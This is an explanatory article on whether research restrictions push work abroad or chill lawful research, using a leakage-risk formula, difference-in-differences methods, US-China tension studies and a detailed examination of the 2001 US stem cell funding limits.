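# Do restrictions on dangerous AI research push it abroad or discourage safety work?

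## What displacement and chilling are and how they are measured

Governments restrict some scientific research because they judge the experiments, or the knowledge they would produce, to be dangerous or wrong. In 2001 the United States limited federal money for work on embryonic stem cells, which come from early embryos and can turn into any type of cell in the body. Since 2014 it has limited some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, where the result could be a pathogen that spreads more easily or does more harm. Governments have also put controls on encryption software and advanced computer chips, and in 2026 the debate over restrictions extended to proposals to ban the development of superintelligent AI.

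Opponents of restrictions on dangerous research tend to predict that the work will move elsewhere, perhaps somewhere less careful, and that the rules will scare people away from research the rules were never meant to cover, including research that would make the field safer. Displacement is restricted work that people do somewhere else because of the restriction. A chilling effect is the loss of lawful research when fear, cost or uncertainty about a rule drives researchers away. Both definitions depend on a comparison with what would have happened without the restriction (the counterfactual), which nobody can observe. For example, a laboratory that opens in Singapore a year after an American ban does not count as displacement if it would have opened anyway.

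### How researchers respond, and to what

Scientists may stop a project when a new rule covers it. Some will move to a country without such a rule, or move the project there. Others will continue at home with money the rule does not cover, from a state government, a charity or a company. Many will change the project into something permitted, and a few may continue in secret. Work that moves or changes funder still produces papers, which list the new address or funder. Economists' estimates miss hidden work because it does not appear in the publication records they use.

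Gene editing provides some evidence that researchers move to countries with weaker rules, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. O'Brien-Udry and Pratt (2022), in *Innovation and Interdependence*, rated the rules of 39 countries, which range from legal bans on altering heritable human cells to loose guidelines. They found that gene-editing researchers became more likely to make such moves after 2012, when a precise editing method called CRISPR greatly reduced the money and equipment a laboratory needed. The finding doesn't show how much work any one rule drove out, because the 2012 change was in technology, not law. The permissive countries also include the United States and China, which attract scientists for many other reasons.

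There are better numbers on topic switching. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, followed US-based scientists as relations with China worsened. They compared 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. From 2019, the China-linked group received 17.5% less US federal funding a year than the comparison group and moved further from its usual topics. China-linked scientists who switched topics lost no significant amount of US funding relative to the comparison group, while those who kept their topics did. In the most exposed fields, such as nanotechnology and electronic hardware, switching did not protect funding. A rule that targets a topic is meant to make people leave it, but no rule had closed these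 scientists' old topics, so their switching looks more like chilling.

The form of a restriction has a large effect on which of these responses a scientist can choose. A funding condition withholds public money from a kind of work but leaves it legal, so a laboratory with a private donor can continue. A licence permits only people and laboratories that meet set conditions to do the work, as the US rules for the most dangerous pathogens do. It adds paperwork and delay, and a small laboratory may decide that the work is no longer worth the trouble. An export control restricts the goods, software or technical knowledge that can cross the border and mostly leaves domestic work alone. Foreign buyers typically respond by starting to make the restricted products themselves. An outright ban applies regardless of who funds the work, so a scientist can only stop, switch to other work, emigrate or continue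 in secret.

### When a restriction lowers total risk

A restriction may still be worth having even if some work moves abroad, depending partly on how much moves and how much more dangerous the work becomes there.

Say a restriction stops D units of work at home, each carrying a risk r. A share L of that work, the leakage share, reappears abroad because of the restriction, and each unit there carries m times the risk it carried at home. Risk at home falls by D·r. Risk abroad rises by D·r·L·m. Total risk therefore falls by

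D·r·(1 − L·m)

and this is above zero only if L is below 1/m.

If D = 100, r = 1 and L = 0.3, 30 of the 100 units move abroad. If foreign laboratories are twice as risky (m = 2), total risk falls by 100 × (1 − 0.6) = 40 units. If they are four times as risky (m = 4), the reduction is 100 × (1 − 1.2) = −20, so total risk rises by 20 units. These numbers are illustrative and come from no study. The objection that work "will just move abroad" holds only if enough of it moves to stop the restriction from lowering total risk. That means all of the work if foreign laboratories are equally careful, half if they are twice as risky, and a quarter if they are four times as risky.

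Chilling reduces the gain from a restriction by S, the amount of risk that the lost safety work would have removed, so the net gain is D·r·(1 − L·m) − S. With m = 2, the net gain is 25 units if S is 15, and the restriction causes a net loss if S is more than 40.

In the formula, D counts only work that stops at home. It excludes a project that replaces a federal grant with company money, even though that project becomes riskier if the grant came with safety conditions that the company does not impose. The formula also ignores the time displaced work takes to restart, and this delay may be useful even when L ends up high. It treats m as a known number, but nobody has a good way to measure the risk in a unit of research, let alone how that risk differs between two countries. L is easier to measure because people and papers can be traced to a location.

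L can come close to 1. Wilson (2009), in *Beggar Thy Neighbor*, studied the tax credits that US states offer for research and development, using data from 1981 to 2004. Companies did more research in the states that offered credits, but nearly all of the increase came from other states. The figure is better read as an upper bound than as a forecast for national restrictions, because the study looked at subsidies that attract research rather than rules that restrict it, and because a company can move a laboratory from Ohio to Indiana far more easily than to another continent.

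### Difference-in-differences and its main trap

To estimate L, or the size of a chill, researchers need a stand-in for the counterfactual. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group, the control group, over the same period. An invented example:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
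| Papers in the restricted field | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| Papers in a similar field outside the rule | 50 | 60 | +10 |
| Estimated effect of the rule | | | −15 |

Output in the restricted field fell slightly, from 100 papers to 95. The comparison field grew by 10 papers over the same period, and if the restricted field had also grown by 10, it would have reached 110. Its actual output was 15 papers, or about 14%, below that.

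The "if" in that sentence is the assumption of parallel trends, which is that both groups would have changed alike without the rule. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that this assumption depends on the scale of measurement. The comparison field grew by 10 papers, which is also 20%. If the restricted field would have grown by 20% too, it would have reached 120 papers, so the shortfall is 25 papers, or 21%. The table doesn't show which of the two answers is right.

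The method also assumes that nobody reacts before the rule begins. If scientists see a ban coming and leave a year early, the "before" figure falls and the later drop looks too small. Researchers normally plot the two groups over earlier years to check that they were moving together. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) addresses the case in which they were not. A gap that opens before the start date may mean that people reacted early, that the groups were drifting apart anyway, or both, and researchers cannot tell which from the plot alone.

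The worst problem in measuring the effect of research restrictions is that the natural control group for American scientists, foreign scientists in the same field, also picks up the displaced work. Suppose a restriction cuts American output from 100 to 70 and, as a result, raises foreign output from 100 to 115. The ratio of American to foreign output falls from 1 to 0.61, a drop of 39%, although American output fell by only 30%. The extra nine points appear because the comparison treats the displaced work as growth that the United States would also have had without the restriction.

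The ratio also doesn't show what share of the lost work moved abroad, which matters most for risk. In this example, 15 of the 30 lost units reappeared abroad, so L is 0.5 and the restriction lowers risk only if foreign work is less than twice as dangerous as domestic work. If domestic output had instead fallen from 100 to 61 while foreign output stayed at 100, the ratio would have dropped by the same 39% with no leakage. This problem affects estimates of what the 2001 stem cell limits did to American research, because they rely on comparisons with other countries.

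*Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) derives the general form of this error for policies whose effects cross borders. A spillover onto the control group biases the estimate in the direction opposite to the spillover. One of the paper's examples is the US Empowerment Zones, which gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. Busso and colleagues used rejected applicant areas, mostly far away, as controls and found significant reductions in poverty. Neumark and Kolko used areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant effect. Benefits from the zones spilling over to the streets just outside them would explain the disagreement.

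Butts proposes marking every control unit that the policy could have affected, so that only unaffected units are used to estimate the counterfactual. This works when spillovers stay local. Scientific work can move anywhere that has the right people and equipment, so the better control for a restricted field is often another field that the rule doesn't cover. The policy can still affect that control, because scientists who switch topics are most likely to move to a neighbouring field.

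The bias can run the other way when foreign scientists depended on the home country. *Scientific Isolation* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) studies researchers in China after the US government made collaboration harder in 2018. It compares those who had worked closely with Americans but no Europeans to those who had worked closely with Europeans but no Americans. Citations to the US-linked group fell by 6%, and its papers in top journals by around 9%. A study that used the US-linked group as the control for American scientists would have understated the American loss. For example, if home output falls from 100 to 70 and foreign output from 100 to 90, the ratio of home to foreign output drops by only 22%, although home output fell by 30%.

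### Measuring a chill: US-China tensions

To measure chilling, researchers must show that people did less of some work even though it stayed lawful. The best evidence comes from the worsening of scientific relations between the United States and China. In 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. It led to 77 cases, many against scientists, and the department closed it in 2022. Also in 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began asking universities to investigate scientists, largely for failing to disclose foreign support. Neither programme banned a subject or made it illegal to write a paper with a colleague in China.

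Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, treat US-China tensions as starting with the 2016 US presidential campaign. They used CVs that researchers post on ORCID, a public register, and data from Dimensions, a database of scientific publications. To measure output, they tracked 45,177 US-based researchers whose names an algorithm classed as ethnically Chinese and 228,139 other US-based researchers. They matched the two groups on publications, co-authors, career age and similar traits from before 2013.

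After 2016 the ethnically Chinese researchers became 8 to 11% less productive than their matched counterparts, depending on the measure. They also stopped publishing altogether at a 10% higher rate, which amounts to roughly 1,858 additional people by the paper's estimate. The productivity estimate has changed since the first version of the paper, for which Fortune (2024) reported a fall of up to 6%.

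The CVs also allow a rough estimate of the leakage share, though for students rather than experiments. Ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enter a US doctoral programme, a drop of 15%, and 2.2 points more likely to enter one in another English-speaking country. Enrolment in China did not rise. Dividing 2.2 by 3.5 gives a leakage share of about 0.6, with wide error margins.

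Flynn and colleagues think that formal rules cannot account for all this, and they give five reasons.

- The declines began in 2016, and the main formal measures date from 2018.
- People whom no measure targeted were affected too. Output fell by about 8% among researchers with professional ties to China and by about as much among those with none. It fell by about 5% among people with Chinese surnames and non-Chinese first names, who are probably second-generation Americans.
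- The drop in enrolment was concentrated in Republican-leaning states. At one public university in such a state, Chinese applications fell by about a third relative to others, before any admissions officer or visa official had made a decision. A university in a Democratic-leaning state saw no such fall.
- Refusals of student visas to Chinese applicants did not jump in 2016.
- In surveys, Chinese scientists report far more fear than their colleagues. In one from 2021, 51% feared surveillance by the US government, against 12% of non-Chinese scientists.

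The strongest of these reasons is the decline among people without ties to China, since a rule about foreign funding or collaboration formally gave them little reason to worry. The timing rules out the 2018 measures as the original cause, but not other events that affected this group around 2016. The surveys came years after the decline began. The application figures are informative about the mechanism but come from only two universities.

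Fear may not explain the whole fall in output. Flynn and colleagues point out that ethnically Chinese professors tend to recruit Chinese doctoral students, so a professor who was not afraid could still have lost the students who ran the experiments. The data also stop in 2019, the ORCID sample over-represents more successful researchers, and names are an imprecise indicator of ethnicity.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) grouped scientists by past collaboration instead of ethnicity. The affected group was 35,140 senior US life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. The control group was 78,086 who had published with people in other foreign countries but not in China. The China-linked scientists were already publishing about six papers a year, compared with three for the control group, so the researchers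 adjusted for earlier output. They also checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before the investigations started.

From 2019 the China-linked scientists published about 2% fewer papers in PubMed, the standard index of medical research, and those papers drew about 10% fewer citations. The scientists did not make up for the lost Chinese collaborations by publishing with colleagues in other countries. Punishment of individuals cannot explain such a broad fall, because the investigations disclosed by July 2021 involved only 214 scientists, at most 0.6% of the affected group. Scientists at universities with publicly reported cases also did no worse than scientists elsewhere.

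Interviews with 12 scientists help explain the effect. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them almost completely shut down their laboratory. Others kept their funding but gave up their Chinese projects because a reporting mistake could lead to an investigation. Several said they had changed research direction as a result.

Jia and colleagues cannot tell whether citations fell because the work got worse or because other scientists preferred not to cite people with Chinese connections. The study period also includes the pandemic, but the decline was visible in 2019 and remains when they exclude papers about COVID.

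Surveys give much larger figures than records of what scientists did. According to a brief from SCCEI, Stanford University's centre on China's economy, Xie and colleagues found in 2023 that 61% of surveyed US scientists of Chinese descent had considered leaving the country and 45% were avoiding federal grant applications. In Li and colleagues' data, 92% of the China-linked scientists were still publishing at the end of 2021, compared with 95% of the comparison group. These measures differ, since scientists can leave the country and keep publishing, but the gap is a reason to prefer records of what people did over reports of what they were considering.

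Flynn and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both compare scientists within the United States, so foreign displacement does not affect their control groups. But scientists in both groups compete for the same grants, so money that a frightened researcher did not apply for may have gone to someone in the control group, which would make the chill look larger than it was. If the chill also reaches the control group, the comparison will understate it, and Li and colleagues found a sign of this. Among Asian scientists, those who had never worked with anyone in China changed topics about as much as those who had, possibly because they expected the same scrutiny.

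## The 2001 US limits on stem cell funding: the effect on American research

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would pay for research on human embryonic stem cells, but only on cells that already existed. The rule applied to one narrow kind of work and not to another field of biology that had started growing quickly at the same time, so economists can use that field as a control group. The difficulty is that the policy was partly a subsidy, since American scientists had previously received no federal money for this work.

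### What the policy allowed

Biologists keep embryonic stem cells as "lines", populations that descend from a single embryo and can divide indefinitely. Making a line destroys the embryo, which is why many people object to the research. James Thomson's group at the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998, with money from Geron, a biotechnology company. The group could not use federal money because the Dickey Amendment, a clause Congress had added to the health budget every year since 1996, barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos.

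The clause left open whether the government could fund work on cells that someone else had already taken from an embryo. Government lawyers decided in January 1999 that it could. Johnson and Williams (2009) report in *Stem Cell Research*, written for the US Congress, that NIH published guidelines in August 2000 for funding research on cell lines that others had made, without federal money, from embryos left over from fertility treatment. NIH invited applications, but the new Bush administration stopped the process in April 2001, before the review group had met, and NIH made no grants under the guidelines.

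Bush's policy added a cut-off date. Federal money could support research on a line only if work to derive it had begun before 9 p.m. Washington time on the day of the announcement (NIH, 2001). The embryo still had to be left over from fertility treatment, and the donors had to have consented without payment. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) ruled out federal money for making or using newer lines, creating embryos for research, or cloning embryos. Bush reasoned that the embryos used for the existing lines had already been destroyed, so funding work on those lines would not encourage anyone to destroy more. The policy did not limit money from states, charities or companies.

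The 2001 policy was a restriction compared with the guidelines of August 2000, which had no cut-off date, but an expansion compared with the money scientists had actually received until then. NIH approved its first spending in February 2002. By Johnson and Williams's figures, it spent $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in the 2004 budget year and $88 million in 2008, when its spending on stem cells of all kinds was $938 million.

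The subsidy was also slow to become usable. The White House counted more than 60 existing lines and NIH eventually registered 78, but many would not grow or were unavailable to American laboratories for legal or regulatory reasons. According to NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, federally funded scientists could buy one or two lines in spring 2002 and 12 in September 2003. By 2007 they could buy 21. These early lines were harder to work with and less genetically stable than newer ones, and contact with mouse cells had made them less suitable for treating patients.

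President Barack Obama removed the cut-off date in March 2009. NIH has since paused approval of new lines while it assesses whether other technologies could reduce the need for embryonic cells, according to its *Stem Cell and Developmental Biology Policy*.

### Separate accounts or separate laboratories

NIH's rules required a group working on both old and new lines to keep separate accounts, not separate buildings. A scientist with an NIH grant could even make new lines in the same university laboratory, as long as the university charged every cost of that work, including its share of overheads, to someone other than the federal government. Descriptions of the policy, including Johnson and Williams's, often state instead that such a group had to build a second laboratory for the new lines.

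Kenney (2005), in *How to Conduct Non-Federal Stem Cell Research*, shows how this worked for salaries. If a professor spends 20% of the time teaching, 50% on an NIH grant and 30% on a new stem cell line, the university divides the salary in the same proportions, and no federal money reaches the stem cell project. Kenney, a lawyer who advised universities on federal grants, points out that the government could have argued instead that if NIH pays half of a salary, it supports half of everything the professor does. Anyone with a dollar of federal salary would then have had to stay away from new lines, but NIH rejected that reading.

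NIH published this guidance on 29 March 2002, more than seven months after the announcement. Until then, lawyers had understood the policy to mean that a university could lose all its federal funding if any federal money went toward work on a new line, according to *US stem cell rules clarified* (Brickley, 2002). Few universities could take that risk, because they received nearly two-thirds of their research budgets from the federal government, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in California Healthline's *Federal Funding Rules Complicate Stem Cell Research*.

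Laboratories still had reason to be cautious after the guidance. Kenney thought an honest accounting mistake was unlikely to bring severe legal penalties, but he found the political and reputational damage at least as worrying, and warned that a single well-publicised case could lead the government to tighten the rules. Some laboratories bought duplicate equipment. At the Burnham Institute in California, Jeanne Loring designed labels to tell federally funded equipment from the rest, while the University of California, Los Angeles split costs by the time spent on each kind of line. Fred Gage, who studied how stem cells become brain cells at the Salk Institute, said in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* that he was limiting his work in the field because it took time and resources away from other things.

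The policy had a chilling effect where a university built a second laboratory that NIH didn't require, or a scientist cut back on work that was legal with private money. These reports are anecdotes, so they don't show how much research the policy prevented. They do suggest that the rule's vagueness caused some of the damage, and that NIH could have avoided part of it by publishing a page of accounting advice in August 2001.

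### How Furman, Murray and Stern measured the effect

The main estimate of the policy's effect on American research comes from *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012). The study starts from a review of the science that NIH prepared for the Bush administration in June 2001, before the policy. The review cited 110 key papers on stem cells. Of these, 17 dealt with human embryonic stem cells, and 16 of the 17 were in the citation database the study used. The study treats each later paper that cited one of the 16 as research building on the early discoveries.

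Earlier researchers had searched for papers by keyword. Furman and colleagues preferred to use citations, which link new work to particular discoveries. They argued that anyone building on the early work would almost have to cite at least one of the core papers. Because they fixed the list of core papers in advance, the policy could not influence which papers were on it.

They assigned each citing paper to the country of its reprint author, the person who handles requests for copies. Counting a paper as American if any of its authors had a US address gave similar results.

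The control group was 51 core papers on RNA interference, a process by which cells use short pieces of RNA to silence genes. The list came from Ambion, a company that sold supplies for this research. Both RNA interference and embryonic stem cell research had a breakthrough in the United States in 1998, both belonged to the same broad area of cell biology, and biologists in 2001 considered them about equally important. No new policy affected RNA interference, and its methods were so different that a laboratory could not easily switch from one field to the other. Scientists who left stem cell research because of the policy were therefore unlikely to appear in the control group.

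The study adds a third comparison to the usual difference-in-differences. Let S be the number of American papers citing the stem cell core divided by the number of foreign papers citing it, and let R be the same ratio for RNA interference. The estimate is then roughly

(S after ÷ S before) ÷ (R after ÷ R before)

A result of 0.6 means that the ratio of American to foreign stem cell work ended up 40% below what the trend in RNA interference would predict. Dividing by the change in R removes the effect of anything that influenced American biology in general, such as the growth of science in other countries or the aftermath of the September 11 attacks. In practice, the economists estimated this with a regression on yearly citation counts from 1996 to 2007, which also adjusts for each core paper's age and how often scientists tend to cite it.

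### The size of the shortfall

Relative to foreign output, American stem cell research was about 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002–2003 and 29% below it in 2004–2007. The largest estimated shortfall in a single year was 60%, in 2003.

These data show that American research recovered after 2003, but not whether it had fully caught up by 2007. In 2006 it was still 34% below the expected level, a clearly significant shortfall. The estimate for 2007 was 21% below, which was no longer statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% below to 20% above.

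American stem cell research still grew under the policy. Up to the end of 2001, 442 papers with a US-based reprint author cited the stem cell core, and 1,604 did so from 2002 to 2007. But the research grew more slowly relative to foreign work than one would expect from RNA interference research.

The study's abstract gives another figure, saying that American research "lagged 35-40 percent behind anticipated levels" on average over the whole period after the policy. A preliminary draft of *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2010) has the same range in its abstract. In that draft, the average shortfall was 37% when papers with any US author were counted as American and 41% when papers were classified by the reprint author's address. The published version also finds 41% for 2002–2007 using reprint authors. The average hides the pattern that matters most for policy, a fall of more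 than half followed by a recovery within about three years.

The 2001 policy allowed federal funding of embryonic stem cell research for the first time, so the 35–40% average cannot show what happens when a government withdraws money. ITIF (2012), a think tank arguing against cuts to federal research budgets, nevertheless cited the figure as the effect of a ban on that funding.

### Who recovered, and with what money

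Furman and colleagues split the American papers by type of institution. Output averaged about 33% below the expected level at the top 25 US research universities and about 46% below it at all other American institutions. The top universities fell behind in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely. The others fell behind in 2001 and had only partly recovered by 2007. Furman and colleagues did not test whether the difference between the two averages could be due to chance, so the difference in recovery is more informative.

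The economists' explanation, which draws on interviews with scientists, is that the best-known universities could raise private money. Their main example is Harvard, which began a large fundraising effort among private donors soon after the announcement and set up the Harvard Stem Cell Institute in 2004. The institute gave out nearly $1.8 million in grants in 2005 and had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. In 2009 it paid out $15.6 million, some of it from a $25 million grant by the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. It kept embryonic stem cell research strictly apart from federally funded work. Cornell, Stanford, Johns Hopkins and several other institutions each had private pledges of more than $10 million. The field as a whole seems to have received about as much private funding as public funding, although precise figures are hard to find.

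The dates only partly fit this explanation. The rebound began in 2004, the year Harvard founded its institute and a year before the institute made its first substantial grants. Earlier donations may explain some of the rebound, but state programmes can't, because almost none of their money had arrived by then.

Another cause of the recovery could be the federal programme. The number of cell lines that federally funded scientists could buy rose from one or two in spring 2002 to 12 in September 2003, just before output began to recover, and NIH attributes the increase to its payments to suppliers. A shortage of usable cells would also help to explain the earlier fall. If so, part of the apparent effect of the restriction came from a new subsidy taking two years to start working. However, the larger supply would mostly have helped scientists who depended on NIH, and it doesn't explain why the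 richest universities recovered most fully.

Working with foreign colleagues was a third way for American scientists to recover. Papers by American authors alone fell well behind, while papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind in 2001 and then showed no further effect. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists without private donors may have worked with colleagues in countries with looser rules and left the restricted experiments to the foreign laboratory. Such a paper still counts as American in the main results if its reprint author works in the United States, so some of the measured recovery may be research that moved abroad.

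The funding condition held back institutions that depended on federal money but only delayed those with the most resources, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to stop a kind of research. That may matter less for a policy like Bush's, whose stated aim was to keep taxpayers from paying for the destruction of embryos. The policy could fully meet that aim even if every privately funded project went ahead.

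### Was the policy the cause?

The most obvious problem is that the 51% shortfall in 2001 came too early to be a response to the policy. Bush announced it in August 2001, and the economists assume that a project takes six months to a year to become a paper. In their 2010 draft, Furman and colleagues wrote that the data did not support the view that enacting the policy had caused the decline. In the published version, they define the cause more broadly, to include the uncertainty after the 2000 presidential election, and accept that this uncertainty may have discouraged researchers more than the policy did.

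There is some independent evidence that scientists were uncertain about funding. Johnson and Williams note that NIH had received only three applications by April 2001, one of which the applicants later withdrew, presumably because scientists did not want to prepare paperwork for money they might never receive. A leading stem cell researcher at the University of California, San Francisco decided to move to Britain before anyone knew what the policy would be.

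But uncertainty does not fully explain the 2001 figure either. The election was not settled until December 2000, so under the economists' assumption about delays, its effects should have appeared only from about the middle of 2001. American scientists had no federal money in 2000 either, but the estimated shortfall that year was a statistically insignificant 11%. The estimates for the years before the policy also vary widely, from 20% above the expected level in 1996 to 37% below it in 1999, as one would expect from a sample of 16 core papers. The evidence that the policy itself had an effect comes mainly from 2002 and 2003, when papers begun after the announcement were coming out.

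Citations are an imperfect measure of research. They miss work that uses an entirely new method and so doesn't need to cite the core papers. They would also mislead if American scientists had stopped citing those papers to avoid attention from their funders, though there is no sign that they did. The 16 core papers date from 1995 on average, three years before anyone had isolated human embryonic stem cells, so some of the papers citing them probably dealt with other kinds of cell, to which the policy did not apply.

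Any research that moved abroad also counts as foreign output in this comparison, which inflates the American shortfall. The study's regression provides a partial check by also comparing foreign stem cell research with foreign research on RNA interference. Foreign stem cell research was 7% above the trend for foreign RNA interference research in 2002–2003 and 28% above it in 2004–2007.

Multiplying the foreign and American results compares American stem cell research with American research on RNA interference, leaving out foreign stem cell work. For 2002–2003 this gives 1.07 × 0.41 = 0.44, a shortfall of 56%, close to the 59% in the main result. For 2004–2007 it gives 1.28 × 0.71 = 0.91, a shortfall of 9%, compared with 29% in the main result. By this measure, the early gap came almost entirely from weaker American output, and most of the later gap came from stronger foreign output.

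But the foreign estimates are too imprecise to rely on. Neither is statistically significant, and the 95% interval for 2004–2007 runs from about 35% below the trend to 150% above it. Even a precise figure would not show whether foreign research grew because of the American policy or for other reasons, such as support from the governments of Britain, Israel and several Asian countries. The study therefore cannot be used to estimate the leakage share.

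The choice of control group matters too. Furman and colleagues repeated the analysis with two alternatives: papers printed next to the core papers in the same journal issues, and stem cell research on adult or animal cells, which the policy did not restrict.

| Control group | 2001 | 2002–2003 | 2004–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA interference | −51% | −59% | −29% |
| Neighbouring papers in the same journals | −37% | −46% | −23% |
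| Other stem cell research | −28% (not significant) | −36% | +5% (not significant) |

All three show a substantial fall in 2002–2003. With other stem cell research as the control, the shortfall in 2001 could be due to chance, and there is no shortfall after 2003.

Furman and colleagues give this last control little weight because scientists can easily move between human embryonic cells and other stem cells, and many laboratories used both. This is a fair reason to distrust the control, but it does not explain the weaker result. If American scientists had switched from embryonic cells to adult or animal ones, American output in the control group would have risen, making the shortfall in embryonic research look larger than it was.

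The weaker result suggests instead that American work on other stem cells was also losing ground to foreign work. In the raw counts, the American share of papers citing the other stem cell research began to fall in 2003. One possible reason is that stem cell research as a whole was growing faster abroad. In that case, the comparison with RNA interference includes a trend the policy did not cause, and the policy's effect was smaller than the headline figure. The other possible reason is that the policy discouraged work it did not cover, since a laboratory that gives up on human embryonic cells may also lose the students, equipment and collaborators it needs for mouse cells. The comparison with other stem cells would then understate the policy's effect. The study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

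## The 2001 US limits on stem cell funding: where the work went and what replaced it

Furman and colleagues estimate that the 2001 policy held back American research on embryonic stem cells for about three years. But in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, which counted papers over the whole decade, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research and mainly shifted the work to states and countries that supported it. They searched Scopus, a large database of scientific publications, and found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells from 1999 to 2010. American scientists had a 34% share of this work, compared with 31% of research on other stem cells and 34% of research on RNA interference, two fields that the policy did not restrict.

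### Why the studies disagree

Both findings can be true, because the field was tiny when the policy began. Vakili and colleagues found only 42 papers, about 2% of their total, from the five years after scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells in November 1998. If Americans had written none of them, the American share for the whole period would hardly have changed. Vakili and colleagues also report that American output lagged behind more permissive countries at first.

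Furman and colleagues could measure the early years because they counted all later papers that cited the field's core discoveries. This gave them hundreds of American papers by the end of 2001, when very few laboratories anywhere had published work on human embryonic stem cells. The sharp fall they found is in this broader body of research.

Levine (2008), in *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research*, also counted citations and found an American shortfall. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, searched by keyword and found that the American share was growing. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, checked search results by hand, kept only papers that reported experiments with the cells, and found that the American share was steady.

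| | Papers counted | Period | US share | US share of RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levine | Those citing the 1998 discovery | 1998–2006 | 36% | 47% |
| Moon and Cho | Those matching keywords | 1998–2008 | 30% | 47%, falling to 34% |
| Vakili and colleagues | Those on the topic, by title and abstract | 1999–2010 | 34% | 34% |
| Löser and colleagues | Those reporting experiments | 2002–2011 | 41–42% | Not measured |

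Much of the disagreement comes from the field used for comparison. Moon and Cho found that the American share of RNA interference papers fell from 47% in 1998–2001 to 34% in 2006–2008, as foreign laboratories took up an American discovery. A study that stops in 2006 therefore measures American stem cell research against a higher benchmark than one that continues to 2010.

Löser and colleagues think RNA interference is a poor comparison, because any laboratory with ordinary skills in molecular biology could use it, whereas human embryonic stem cells were scarce and needed specially trained people to grow them. They looked only at the American share of embryonic stem cell papers, which was 41.2% in 2002–2006 and 41.6% in 2007–2011. They were responding to DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues, who had reported in *The Race Is On* (2012) that American publication was slowing compared with publication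 by foreign laboratories.

The steady American share of embryonic stem cell research is good evidence against a decade-long decline, but much weaker evidence about the policy's early effect, because both periods began after the announcement. We also can't assume the share would have stayed flat without the policy. Löser and colleagues found that the American share of research on induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells reprogrammed to behave like embryonic ones, fell from 67% in 2008 to 49% in 2011 as other countries joined in. Governments hardly regulated this work. If the American share of embryonic stem cell research would also have started high and then fallen without the policy, a flat 41% could conceal an early loss.

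A baseline from before the policy would settle this, but Moon and Cho found only 14 American papers from 1998 to 2001. Löser and colleagues accept that the policy may have delayed American research for a short time after 2001, so they disagree with Furman and colleagues less than their conclusion suggests.

### What other countries gained

Vakili and colleagues sorted other countries by their rules on embryonic stem cells. They classed 34 as flexible, including Britain, Israel, Singapore and China, and 10 as constrained, including Germany, Japan and France.

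| Share of papers, to 2010 | Embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells, from 1999 | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

Vakili and colleagues believe that the American policy encouraged research in countries with flexible rules, but in their figures these countries seem to have gained mostly at the expense of countries with constrained rules. The flexible countries' share of embryonic stem cell research was 11 percentage points higher than their share of other stem cell research. The American share was also 5 points higher, while the constrained countries' share was 17 points lower. Individual American projects may still have moved abroad, but these totals show no sign of a large and lasting transfer from the United States.

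The table also suggests that stricter rules have larger effects. Constrained countries typically made some embryonic stem cell research illegal, and their share of that field was less than half their share of the other two fields. The rules don't account for the whole gap, since Levine found that Japan and France also did less than expected in RNA interference. The classification is also debatable, because Moon and Cho group Japan with the permissive countries.

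The most direct evidence that American policy influenced foreign decisions comes from interviews that Dominique McMahon conducted in China, India and Brazil for a doctoral thesis quoted by Vakili and colleagues. Several people in each country told McMahon that regenerative medicine was a strategic field to enter because some countries, particularly the United States, were reluctant to pursue embryonic stem cell research. Interviewees in all three countries thought this reluctance gave them a real chance to make a difference.

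Publication counts can't reveal motives like these, but they can show whether a country did unusually well. China did not do unusually well by Vakili and colleagues' figures, producing 6% of embryonic stem cell papers, compared with 11% of papers on other stem cells and 13% on RNA interference. The most striking gains were in small countries. Levine found that Israel's share of research related to embryonic stem cells was 6.5 times its share of comparable biology, and Singapore's was 8.8 times. Both governments had long permitted and funded the work, so much of this growth would probably have happened without the US limits.

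### Joint papers with foreign scientists

American scientists could also keep working on embryonic stem cells by joining a foreign group. Almost 30% of American papers in the field had a foreign co-author, according to Vakili and colleagues. From 2002 to 2010, Americans worked with scientists in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with those in constrained ones, compared with 1.5 times as often in the two comparison fields. Vakili and colleagues suggest that these partnerships were a hedge against the restrictions at home.

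But flexible countries also had many more embryonic stem cell scientists to work with. They produced 54% of the papers, while constrained countries produced 11%, a ratio of 4.9. In the comparison fields, the ratio was about 1.5. Americans seem to have chosen partners roughly in proportion to who was available in all three fields, so the figure of 3.9 is not evidence that anyone went abroad to get around the funding rules.

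### The loss in making new cell lines

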